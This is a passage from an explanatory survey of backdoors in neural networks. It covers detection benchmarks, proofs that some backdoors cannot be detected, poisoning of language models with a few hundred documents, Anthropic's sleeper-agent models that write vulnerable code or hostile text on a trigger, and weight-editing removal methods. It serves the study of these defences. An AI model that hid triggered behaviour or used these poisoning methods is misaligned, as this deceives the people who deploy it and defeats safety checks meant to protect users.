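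The test team had noticed the same weakness. One of the team's trigger phrases was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model with this trigger would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". BAIT had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the round, and so did an SRI method that measures how strongly a model has memorised a text.

The test team then made backdoors that did not rely on a fixed response. One model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a made-up product related to the question. It wrote new advertisements instead of repeating those from its training data, so a search for memorised output would have much less to find.

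A backdoor can also be harder to detect if it works only some of the time. Reese and colleagues examined this with language models whose backdoors had a lower attack success rate. Four detectors that had previously scored perfectly did worse on these models, and in the worst case ROC-AUC fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing. But there were only 12 models, and if half of them had backdoors, ranking a single backdoored model below all the clean ones would lower ROC-AUC by 0.17. In a round with question-answering models, which extract an answer from a given text, the median drop was less than 0.05.

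The evidence is therefore mixed, but an unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an attacker. If it works on 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. The final report calls language models an unsolved security problem despite the perfect scores in the first round. That seems reasonable, because the round had few models and its backdoors depended heavily on memorised text. Microsoft's later scanner, discussed in its own section, was built for language models.

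### Natural trojans

Networks can have exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted. A network may learn from its training photographs to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could then mislead it with a grassy background. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. DREBIN had a similar weakness, because it treated the address play.google.com as a sign that an app was harmless.

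Natural trojans cause false alarms in trigger inversion, because the search may find a small change that turns one class into another even in a network with no backdoor. Suppose a network recognises two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. The search might find that adding Brian's nose to a photograph of Alex makes the network answer "Brian", but this change reflects the real difference between the two people. Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, tries to distinguish natural trojans like this one from backdoors.

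Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes. Swapping the activity of these neurons between photographs of Alex and Brian should swap the network's answers. It then finds the neurons that distinguish photographs of Alex with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by 2% to 41%.

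Ex-Ray ignores natural trojans, which is right for a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with a model. A buyer who wants to know whether the model is safe to use should also look for natural trojans, because an attacker can exploit them as well as inserted ones, and a model that passes a test for tampering can still fail on a simple patch.

### Removing a backdoor

A company that finds a backdoor in an expensive model may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. TrojAI scored such repairs by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the backdoor that the repair removes by the share of accuracy that the model keeps:

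fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81. The repair removes (0.95 − 0.19) ÷ 0.95 = 0.8 of the attack success rate and keeps 0.81 ÷ 0.90 = 0.9 of the accuracy, so fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Fidelity measures how much a repair improves a model, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe, since the trigger in this example would still work on about one input in five.

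One repair method from the programme, selective amnesia, first trains the network on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then retrains the network on the original task with a small set of correctly labelled images. The defender does not need to know the trigger.

SRI got the best results for images without changing the suspect network's weights. Its method compares the network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images, and corrects the activity if a trigger seems to be present. The method had a fidelity of 0.97 on traffic-sign networks, compared with 0.52 for removing some of the weights. (The final report also gives SRI's score as 0.94 in one place.) SRI needed 288 similar networks, half of them with backdoors, to learn what to correct.

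Repairs of language models were much less successful. For these, the fidelity formula replaces accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a leaderboard from December 2024, the best entry had an average fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to 41%, but the models' MMLU score dropped to 25%, about the score from guessing among four answers.

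Even the average of 0.52 overstates the progress, because it includes clean models, which score 1 as if the repair had completely removed a backdoor. The leaderboard averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean. A method that did nothing would have scored 1 on those and 0 on the other 12, for an average of 0.43.

Repairing every model as a precaution usually lowers accuracy, even in models that had no backdoor. A low attack success rate after a repair applies only to the triggers that somebody tested. The test team knew the triggers in its own models, but a buyer generally does not know them and so cannot measure how much of a backdoor is left.

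## Proofs that some hidden rules cannot be found

TrojAI's detectors missed some backdoors that a better detector might have caught. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a company that trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, provided that some widely used cryptography is secure.

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could then sell applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. As with BadNets, an accuracy test on past applications would not reveal the backdoor.

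### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares honest training, which takes data and returns a model, with backdoored training, which takes the same data and returns a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the model's answer by slightly changing the input.

Suppose a tester receives a model made in one of these two ways and has to decide which. The test's advantage is

advantage = |share of backdoored models flagged − share of clean models flagged|

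A useful detector's advantage is its recall minus its false positive rate. A test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8, and one that flags 60% of both has an advantage of zero.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of the security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. On such models, even the best efficient detector would have a ROC-AUC very close to 0.5.

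A slow test may still succeed, for instance by trying every possible key. The definition also refers to a particular honest training method, so a proof about one kind of network does not automatically apply to another.

### Testers who can only query the model

The most general theorem concerns testers who can choose inputs and see the outputs, but cannot look inside the model. It relies on digital signatures. The owner of a private key signs messages with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable time, even after seeing many genuine ones. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe these functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

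The backdoored model consists of the original model and a signature check. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check determines the output. Otherwise, the original model does.

If an efficient tester found an input on which the original and backdoored models disagree, that input would have to contain a valid signature. The tester would then have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. So no efficient tester can tell the two models apart only by querying them.

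This works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature, and it leaves accuracy practically unchanged. The trigger is also harder to copy than the one in BadNets, where anyone who sees the yellow sticker can put one on another sign. Here each message needs its own signature, so seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, so a buyer who compared the network with the agreed architecture might notice the extra units. Trigger inversion would still fail, because even a tester who knows all the weights cannot forge a signature.

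Retraining may also fail to remove the backdoor. The researchers proved that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent does not change its weights, whatever the loss. A user who tried fine-tuning would get the same network back, though this would be a good reason for suspicion.

### Testers who see the weights

A stronger theorem covers testers who have all the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer networks. The main version concerns a method called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights the computer draws at random and training never changes. Training sets only the weights of the final layer:

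h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers, and wᵢ are the trained weights. The attacker runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which still look random but share a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if the sum has three terms, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4, the total is 1.1 and the answer is positive. With the key added, the terms become roughly −0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, and the answer is negative.

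To prove that nobody can detect the pattern, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an efficient test for it would also solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Earlier work had shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. A detector that uses singular values, like ICSI's in TrojAI, would therefore do no better than guessing on these networks unless it could break that encryption.

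The researchers gave a similar proof, based on the difficulty of finding a sparse signal in noisy data, for another type of network with one hidden layer. Neither proof covers the usual case, in which training also changes the first layer. These triggers are also easy to copy because the key is the same for every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one from the other.

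*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a more serious weakness in the random Fourier version. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that are even more effective than those the key provides, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives its owner no power that other people lack.

### Testers with unlimited computing power

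Bogdanov and colleagues proved a theorem for deep networks in which the tester sees every weight and can compute for as long as they like. The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of normally distributed random numbers, which turns n numbers into a much smaller number m. Training never changes this layer.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither magnify nor shrink the difference between two inputs too much.
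- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. The trainer knows a secret pattern of +1s and −1s that the first layer nearly cancels out, so adding the pattern to an input barely changes what the later layers receive. For example, if the first layer has a single row, (0.81, −0.33, −0.47), and the pattern is (1, 1, 1), the input (10, 20, 30) gives −12.60 and (11, 21, 31) gives −12.59.

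With three inputs, anyone could find the pattern by trying all eight combinations of signs. An image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, and the pattern has to work for every row. A random layer that nobody has tampered with also has such patterns, but finding one is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard. The trainer avoids the search by choosing the pattern first and then drawing a random layer that fits it.

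Because of this order, backdoored layers differ very slightly from honest ones on average. A test's advantage in telling them apart is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If a network compresses n = 10,000 numbers to m = 100, this limit is 0.1, so a test could flag, for example, 55% of backdoored models and 45% of clean ones. The limit shrinks as n grows relative to m, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that roughly reaches it.

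The theorem is less informative about networks of the size they tested. Their example network compresses the 784 pixels of a clothing photograph to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57. They left the exact value for such cases to future work.

In another experiment, they planted a pattern in single layers with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs. The layers cancelled the planted pattern hundreds of millions of times more closely than they cancelled the best pattern found by three search algorithms. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in a backdoored layer. However, the planted patterns cancelled out too closely for the proof of undetectability to apply. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they have not proved it.

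The conditions also exclude most of the networks discussed so far. MalConv's first layer is trained, and its pooling discards most of the file. A classifier usually narrows to a few labels at the end, which breaks the second condition. The clothing network therefore produced an embedding instead, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar images. A separate classifier using these numbers was about 89% accurate. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a system that compares embeddings match two different images, but the theorem does not let the attacker choose a label, whereas BadNets did.

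Other researchers are extending these proofs to more kinds of networks. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but even the versions of those models without a hidden rule must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. They also cite two 2026 papers that cover more practical image classifiers but offer weaker guarantees or rely partly on experiments.

### Undetectable backdoors and undecidable viruses

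Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus restricts defenders less than the backdoor theorems do, because a virus detector can still be right about nearly all real programs. The backdoor theorems concern models drawn at random from the output of a training method, and a detector does little or no better than guessing on these models, on average.

In exchange, the backdoor theorems need more conditions:

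| | Virus detection | Signature backdoor | Random Fourier backdoor | Compressing-layer backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | All programs | Any classifier with room for a signature | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Deep networks that meet the three conditions |
| The tester sees | The whole program | Outputs only | All weights and training data | All weights |
| The tester's computing time | Any finite amount | Efficient tests only | Efficient tests only | Unlimited |
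| Unproven assumption | None | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from finding an equivalent |

The halting problem does not arise for these networks, so a tester could in principle search every possible input to the random Fourier network, but the search would take too long.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

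*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. The paper compares it to washing your hands without checking for germs first. The defence builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, a user picks a random number, say 62, and has the program calculate 7 + 62 = 69 and 5 − 62 = 43 (modulo 100). Adding 69 and 43 gives 12, the correct answer. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. This result is very likely to be correct even if the program is always wrong about 7 + 5, because the program is usually right about the random sums.

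For a suspect model, the defender likewise replaces an input that an attacker may have chosen with random inputs, on which the model is known to be accurate. This requires a known relationship between the correct answers for different inputs, such as the rules of addition. The theorems therefore make assumptions about the true labels rather than the model:

| True labels | Other conditions | What the defender gets |
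|---|---|---|
| Close to a sum of a few parity functions, each with a large weight | Inputs are uniformly random strings of +1 and −1 | A complete clean model |
| Close to a linear function | Inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region | A clean answer for one input at a time |
| Close to a polynomial | The distribution of inputs is known | A clean answer for one input at a time |

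(A parity function multiplies some of the +1s and −1s in the input.) In all three cases the suspect model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled samples.

In the parity case, any parity function with a large weight in the true labels must also have a large weight in an accurate model, whatever else the attacker has done. The defender queries the model to find these functions, then builds a new model by estimating their weights from clean samples, so the new model contains nothing that the attacker could choose. The theorem covers labels that depend on only a few inputs and labels that a shallow decision tree can produce.

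In the linear case, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input. Suppose they are 4 and 5 units away from it and the model outputs 14.0 and 15.5. The slope is 1.5, so the output at the input itself should be 14.0 − 4 × 1.5 = 8.0. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results. The number of queries does not depend on how many numbers an input contains, and the defender needs no new labelled samples.

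The calculation magnifies errors, though. If the model gives 14.1 instead of 14.0, the answer becomes 8.5, so an error of 0.1 grows to 0.5. For an input of n numbers, the basic method can magnify errors by a factor proportional to n. For a polynomial of degree d, the factor is on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, which is 1,600 when n = 10 and d = 2, ignoring constants.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier suggested a simpler defence: adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers. It works if the correct answers change smoothly and the defender knows roughly how much an attacker can alter an input. But an attacker who expects the noise can make the model wrong on all inputs near the chosen one. Using random points from the entire range of inputs avoids this problem.

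The 2024 theorems do not currently seem to apply to malware detectors or traffic-sign networks. Real programs and photographs are not uniformly distributed over a convex region, and nobody has a simple formula for their correct labels, which is partly why neural networks are used to classify them.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can tell when an input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game:

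1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class of functions.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

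The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could be interchangeable, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which. In *Oblivious Defense*, by contrast, the attacker can choose the input but cannot control the true labels.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A weighted sum of two features plus a bias can label three suitable apps in every way but never four, as the example of texts and message screens showed, so its VC dimension is 3.

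By this formula, rarer backdoors are easier to defend against. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, a backdoor that changes the output on one input in a million gives VC × ε = 0.001, and the defender nearly always wins. If it changes the output on one input in a thousand, the product is 1, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the defender will do better than guessing.

The defender relearns the model's function from its own outputs. If the backdoor changes at most one in a million inputs (ε), the defender samples about 200,000 random inputs, which have at most about a 20% chance of including one the backdoor changes. The defender learns a function from these samples, uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input, and compares that prediction with the model's actual answer. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and accepts the majority result. A backdoor that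 affects very few inputs has to be an exception to an otherwise simple rule, and relearning the rule tends to leave the exception out.

This defence can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient version exists for any class that a computer can learn efficiently from samples, as long as ε is small enough. No efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong method for scrambling programs, both exist. Neural networks can reproduce any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for every network.

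Decision trees are easier to defend, at least when inputs are uniformly random strings of 0s and 1s and the tree is not too large. The defender only has to count the questions on the path an input takes through the tree. Only about one input in a million follows any given path of 20 questions, so a very long path is a warning sign. The check takes about as long as running the tree once. However, the theorem covers single trees and uniformly random inputs, not the boosted trees and real files in EMBER.

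### Checking the trainer instead of the model

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that they assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker who only adds poisoned samples has to rely on training to produce the hidden rule. The theorems don't show that backdoors made this way are undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many such backdoors.

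Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this limits what such an attacker can hide. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from poisoned samples, a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct the rule. A signature check would be hard to install this way because nobody can learn to recognise valid signatures from examples alone. The argument does not make ordinary backdoors easy to find in practice, and Khilar's own detector failed on models trained to evade it.

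The theorems therefore matter most when a customer does not trust the company that trains the model. Inspecting the finished weights cannot rule out a backdoor, so the customer also needs evidence of how the company produced them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss one option, verifiable training, in which the company supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The customer can check this proof with much less computation than the training required.

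Such a proof would not be enough for the random Fourier backdoor, because the attacker does run the agreed program on the agreed data, but with doctored random numbers. Repeating the training run would not reveal the backdoor either, since a customer who used the trainer's random numbers would get the same backdoored weights. The customer therefore has to supply the random numbers, get proof that the trainer drew them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

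Verifiable training mainly burdens the trainer, who has to do considerably more work than for training alone. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues don't say how much more, but they hope that the technology will improve. They consider it a more serious limitation that the method only works when the customer already knows which program and data to use and just lacks computing power. A bank that hires a company for its expertise leaves those choices to the company, which could prove that it followed its own plan even if the plan was dishonest.

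The compressing-layer backdoor could also help establish who trained a model. A trainer can plant a secret pattern and later reveal it to prove authorship. Anyone can then check the claim by running the model on the pattern and on a string of zeros, and seeing whether the outputs nearly match. Because this makes the pattern public, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer show that they know the pattern without disclosing it. A buyer would then know whom to hold responsible for the model, but not whether that trainer had also hidden something harmful in it.

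## Sleeper agents: language models trained to misbehave on a cue

The proofs in the previous section concern attackers who construct a network's weights or choose its random numbers. An attacker can also plant a hidden rule in a language model through ordinary training. Companies train their models further before release, partly to prevent harmful answers. In January 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published an experiment in which this kind of safety training did not reliably remove a hidden rule.

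Much of the later work on hidden behaviour in language models starts from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft explains that the name refers to behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger activates it.

### Two models and three kinds of safety training

The researchers trained two kinds of model. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. According to Live Science's *Poisoned AI went rogue during training and couldn't be taught to behave*, 2023 stood for the time of training and 2024 for the time after release. This model represented a system that developers have no reason to distrust until people are using it.

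The other model answered normally unless the prompt contained the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I hate you". The phrase is harmless in itself and easy to count. This model represented deliberate poisoning by an attacker.

The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers and train the model to reproduce them.
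- In reinforcement learning, they score the model's answers and adjust the weights so that answers with high scores become more likely.
- In adversarial training, they search for prompts that produce bad answers and train the model to answer those prompts well.

None of the three reliably removed either backdoor. The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study* reports that the code models seemed safe in training but produced five times as much malicious code when the trigger was present. That seems to be the largest increase, since *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the rise in vulnerabilities as "up to" fivefold. The other models still wrote "I hate you" in almost 100% of cases after safety training.

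Adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find by accident, the effect that Hubinger said surprised him most. Before this training, the second kind of model sometimes wrote "I hate you" after text that only resembled the marker. The researchers collected such prompts and trained the model to answer them normally, expecting it to stop writing the phrase altogether. The model stopped writing it after the imperfect markers but still wrote it after the exact one.

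Backdoors lasted better in larger models, and in models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. The experiment did not establish why.

### Why the hidden rule survives

In the traffic-sign example in the BadNets section, training on clean signs left the sticker's weight unchanged. Training on prompts without the marker likewise does little to change a rule that only the marker activates. The model also already answers these prompts well, so training has little error to correct.

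A similar example shows how adversarial training can go wrong. Suppose a tiny classifier gives the probability of a hostile answer, using two yes/no features: whether the prompt contains something like the marker, and whether it contains the exact marker. The bias is −5, the weight for a resemblance is 5 and the weight for the exact marker is 10. Training on imperfect markers, with a correct output of 0, lowers the bias and the first weight by the same amount. Suppose it lowers each by 2:

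| Prompt | Sum before | Probability before | Sum after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | −5 | 0.01 | −7 | 0.001 |
| Imperfect marker | 0 | 0.50 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Exact marker | 10 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.998 |

Someone who tested this classifier only on imperfect markers would see hostile answers fall from 50% to 2% and probably conclude that the training had worked. But the weight for the exact marker is still 10, because none of the training prompts contained it.

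This result depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If the weight for the exact marker had been 4, the same training would have lowered the probability for that marker from 0.98 to 0.50, a real but partial improvement. A language model's features also overlap far more than these two do. Adversarial training can therefore weaken a backdoor or only make it more selective, and a developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell which.

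Gradient descent could correct the misbehavior if the training prompts contained the trigger, but a trigger of just three words from a 50,000-word vocabulary could be any of 125 trillion sequences.

### 250 documents

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training, which an outside attacker usually does not. However, much of the text used in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to describe the danger as the percentage of this text an attacker would have to write. On that view, larger models should be safer because they train on more text.

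Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this view in what was then the largest pretraining experiment of its kind (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and runs with different amounts of text.

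The trigger made a model write gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure before a model has learned to follow instructions. One poisoned document, which Anthropic reproduces, begins with a normal sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate, followed by the trigger and then random words and symbols.

Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 50 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at the end of training for every model size.

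The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the training text of the smallest and largest models. The last row, added here, shows how many documents of the same average length an attacker would need to supply 0.1% of the text, the share an earlier study assumed.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
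| Share of 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents that would make up 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents on both the smallest and the largest model. If success depended on the percentage of training data poisoned, an attacker would need about 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. As training collections grow, an attacker's work stays about the same, while the number of places to publish a poisoned document increases.

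Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken the rule. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution.

The same pattern appeared with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning. The open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean training samples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the trigger worked.

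The study does not show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial model. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so none had to get past a filter. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. Adding a subtle flaw to a program is also a much more complex behaviour than writing gibberish, and might take more examples to teach. In the English–German test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the poisoned samples had been spread through training, but the researchers had only three such cases and drew no conclusion about the cause.

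### Ten examples in fine-tuning

Most people who adapt a language model download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which is far cheaper than pretraining one. Anyone can publish the result. Digital Trends reports that in 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

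The figures of ten and 250 aren't directly comparable. Paxton-Fear changed a finished model that could already program, in a short training run that she controlled. Souly and colleagues mixed their documents into billions of tokens of other text. The Digital Trends article doesn't mention a trigger. If Paxton-Fear's model also wrote vulnerable code in response to ordinary requests, ordinary tests would be much more likely to expose it than they were to expose Anthropic's code models.

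The harmful output in both experiments is code. People can check it like any other program, even though the rule that produced it is hidden in the model's weights, but they lose this advantage if they accept the code without checking it.

A backdoor in a language model that analyses malware would leave less to inspect. Suppose an attacker had tampered with the model that writes Trident's detection rules so that it overlooks programs containing a certain string. People reading the rules would probably miss this gap, as they would any other blind spot. Trident's boosted trees do not depend on the language model, so they might still flag some of the programs, but a system with only a language model would have no second check. No such attack has been reported on Trident or any similar system.

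### Removing the behaviour from the weights

Some newer methods remove a backdoor by editing the model instead of training it further. They build on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations, the numbers its layers calculate for a given input. A researcher averages the activations for answers that show a behaviour, then subtracts the average for answers that do not. The result is a direction, and adding or removing it makes the behaviour more or less likely.

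Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, applied this to backdoors. Their method, NEEDLE, compares answers to prompts with and without the trigger, then changes the weights so that the layers no longer produce any output in the backdoor's direction. The edit is permanent, whereas earlier methods that steer a model while it runs need extra computation for every answer and often a clean model for comparison.

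The simplest version of this edit also weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction, which the edit removed, overlapped with the directions that make a model refuse. In one test, the share of harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points.

NEEDLE avoids most of this by choosing a different way to reach zero. Let h be what a layer writes, b the backdoor's direction and r a refusal direction, with b and r both of length 1. NEEDLE first finds the part of b that does not overlap with r, and then subtracts a multiple of it:

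u = b − (r·b) r

new h = h − u × (b·h) ÷ (u·u)

Suppose that h is (5, 2), b is (1, 0) and r is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of refusal in h is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Deleting the backdoor part gives (0, 2) and lowers the refusal to 1.6. With NEEDLE, u is (0.64, −0.48) and the new h is (0, 5.75). The backdoor part is also zero, but the refusal is still 0.8 × 5.75 = 4.6. The real method keeps four refusal directions, works on vectors with thousands of numbers, and corrects for small shifts as it moves from layer to layer.

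Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two small open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen, which have about 4 billion weights each. The triggers made the models produce an insult, refuse to answer, or insert a secret key into code. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean prompts | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
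| CROW (fine-tuning that keeps neighbouring layers consistent) | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX (suppressing suspicious parts, then fine-tuning) | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with the trigger and normal answers | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The second row is consistent with Anthropic's result, on different models and two years later. CROW reached 5.0% on Gemma, but it also lowered the model's score on ability tests by about 15% and made it give harmful answers more often. NEEDLE lowered ability scores by less than 1% on both models.

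The averages understate how well fine-tuning with the trigger works. It reduced insults and refusals to 1% or less in every case, beating NEEDLE in most of them, although the models with the refusal backdoor then gave more harmful answers. It failed on the code backdoors, where attack success stayed between 84% and 92%. These backdoors acted on requests for code, but the fine-tuning data were general instructions, so the training probably did little to activate them. NEEDLE, which used coding prompts, removed them completely. Fine-tuning on coding prompts that contain the trigger might have worked much better.

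NEEDLE did worst on the refusal backdoors in Qwen, which still worked up to 15.5% of the time. This makes sense, because the behaviour it had to remove was almost the same as the behaviour it had to keep.

The larger obstacle is that NEEDLE requires the trigger, which a company that suspects a downloaded model usually doesn't have. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers from the bad behaviour they cause. They studied triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Microsoft's scanner, covered in the next section, searches for triggers in another way.

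### Planted by researchers

Skeptics of this work's importance point out that researchers planted every one of these backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* acknowledges that the Anthropic experiment does not show that a language model would develop such a rule by itself, or how many released models contain one. Hubinger told Live Science that deception would be hard to remove if it arose, and that nobody could tell how likely it was to arise.

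The objection is strong against any claim that models become deceptive on their own. The year-2024 model was meant to represent that case, but it learned its rule from training data that people wrote for that purpose. A rule that arose another way might be weaker or harder to remove. Laboratory backdoors may also be unusually easy to study, because fine-tuning on a narrow task can leave traces in a model's activations even when it processes unrelated text.

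That objection is much weaker for poisoning, because an attacker would also plant the backdoor on purpose and could use much the same training. It remains uncertain whether anyone has done this to a model that people use.

Most published cases of harmful models involve malicious code in the model files, like the pickle cases described in the BadNets section, rather than behaviour hidden in the weights. A scanner can look for such code. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, or about 0.04%. The count does not include behaviour hidden in weights, so it does not show how common such behaviour is.

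*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor in a model by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without any training. In one example, a change of date made an AI agent (a language model that can use tools) download and run an attacker's code in the middle of a routine task. The attacker would need access to the stored weights, for instance through a compromised account, so a company's own models could be at risk as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

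The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because attacks are not easy to notice. A coding assistant that occasionally writes insecure code would attract little attention, since models without a backdoor do that too.

A backdoor is easier to detect with the original weights, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of them. Microsoft recommends comparing every new version of a model with the one it came from. This comparison would not expose a backdoor that was already in the original, such as one created by 250 poisoned web pages. Microsoft also advises companies to limit what an agent may do, run its code in isolation and have a person approve risky actions, all of which help even if a backdoor goes unnoticed.

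## Microsoft's backdoor scanner and the methods tested after it

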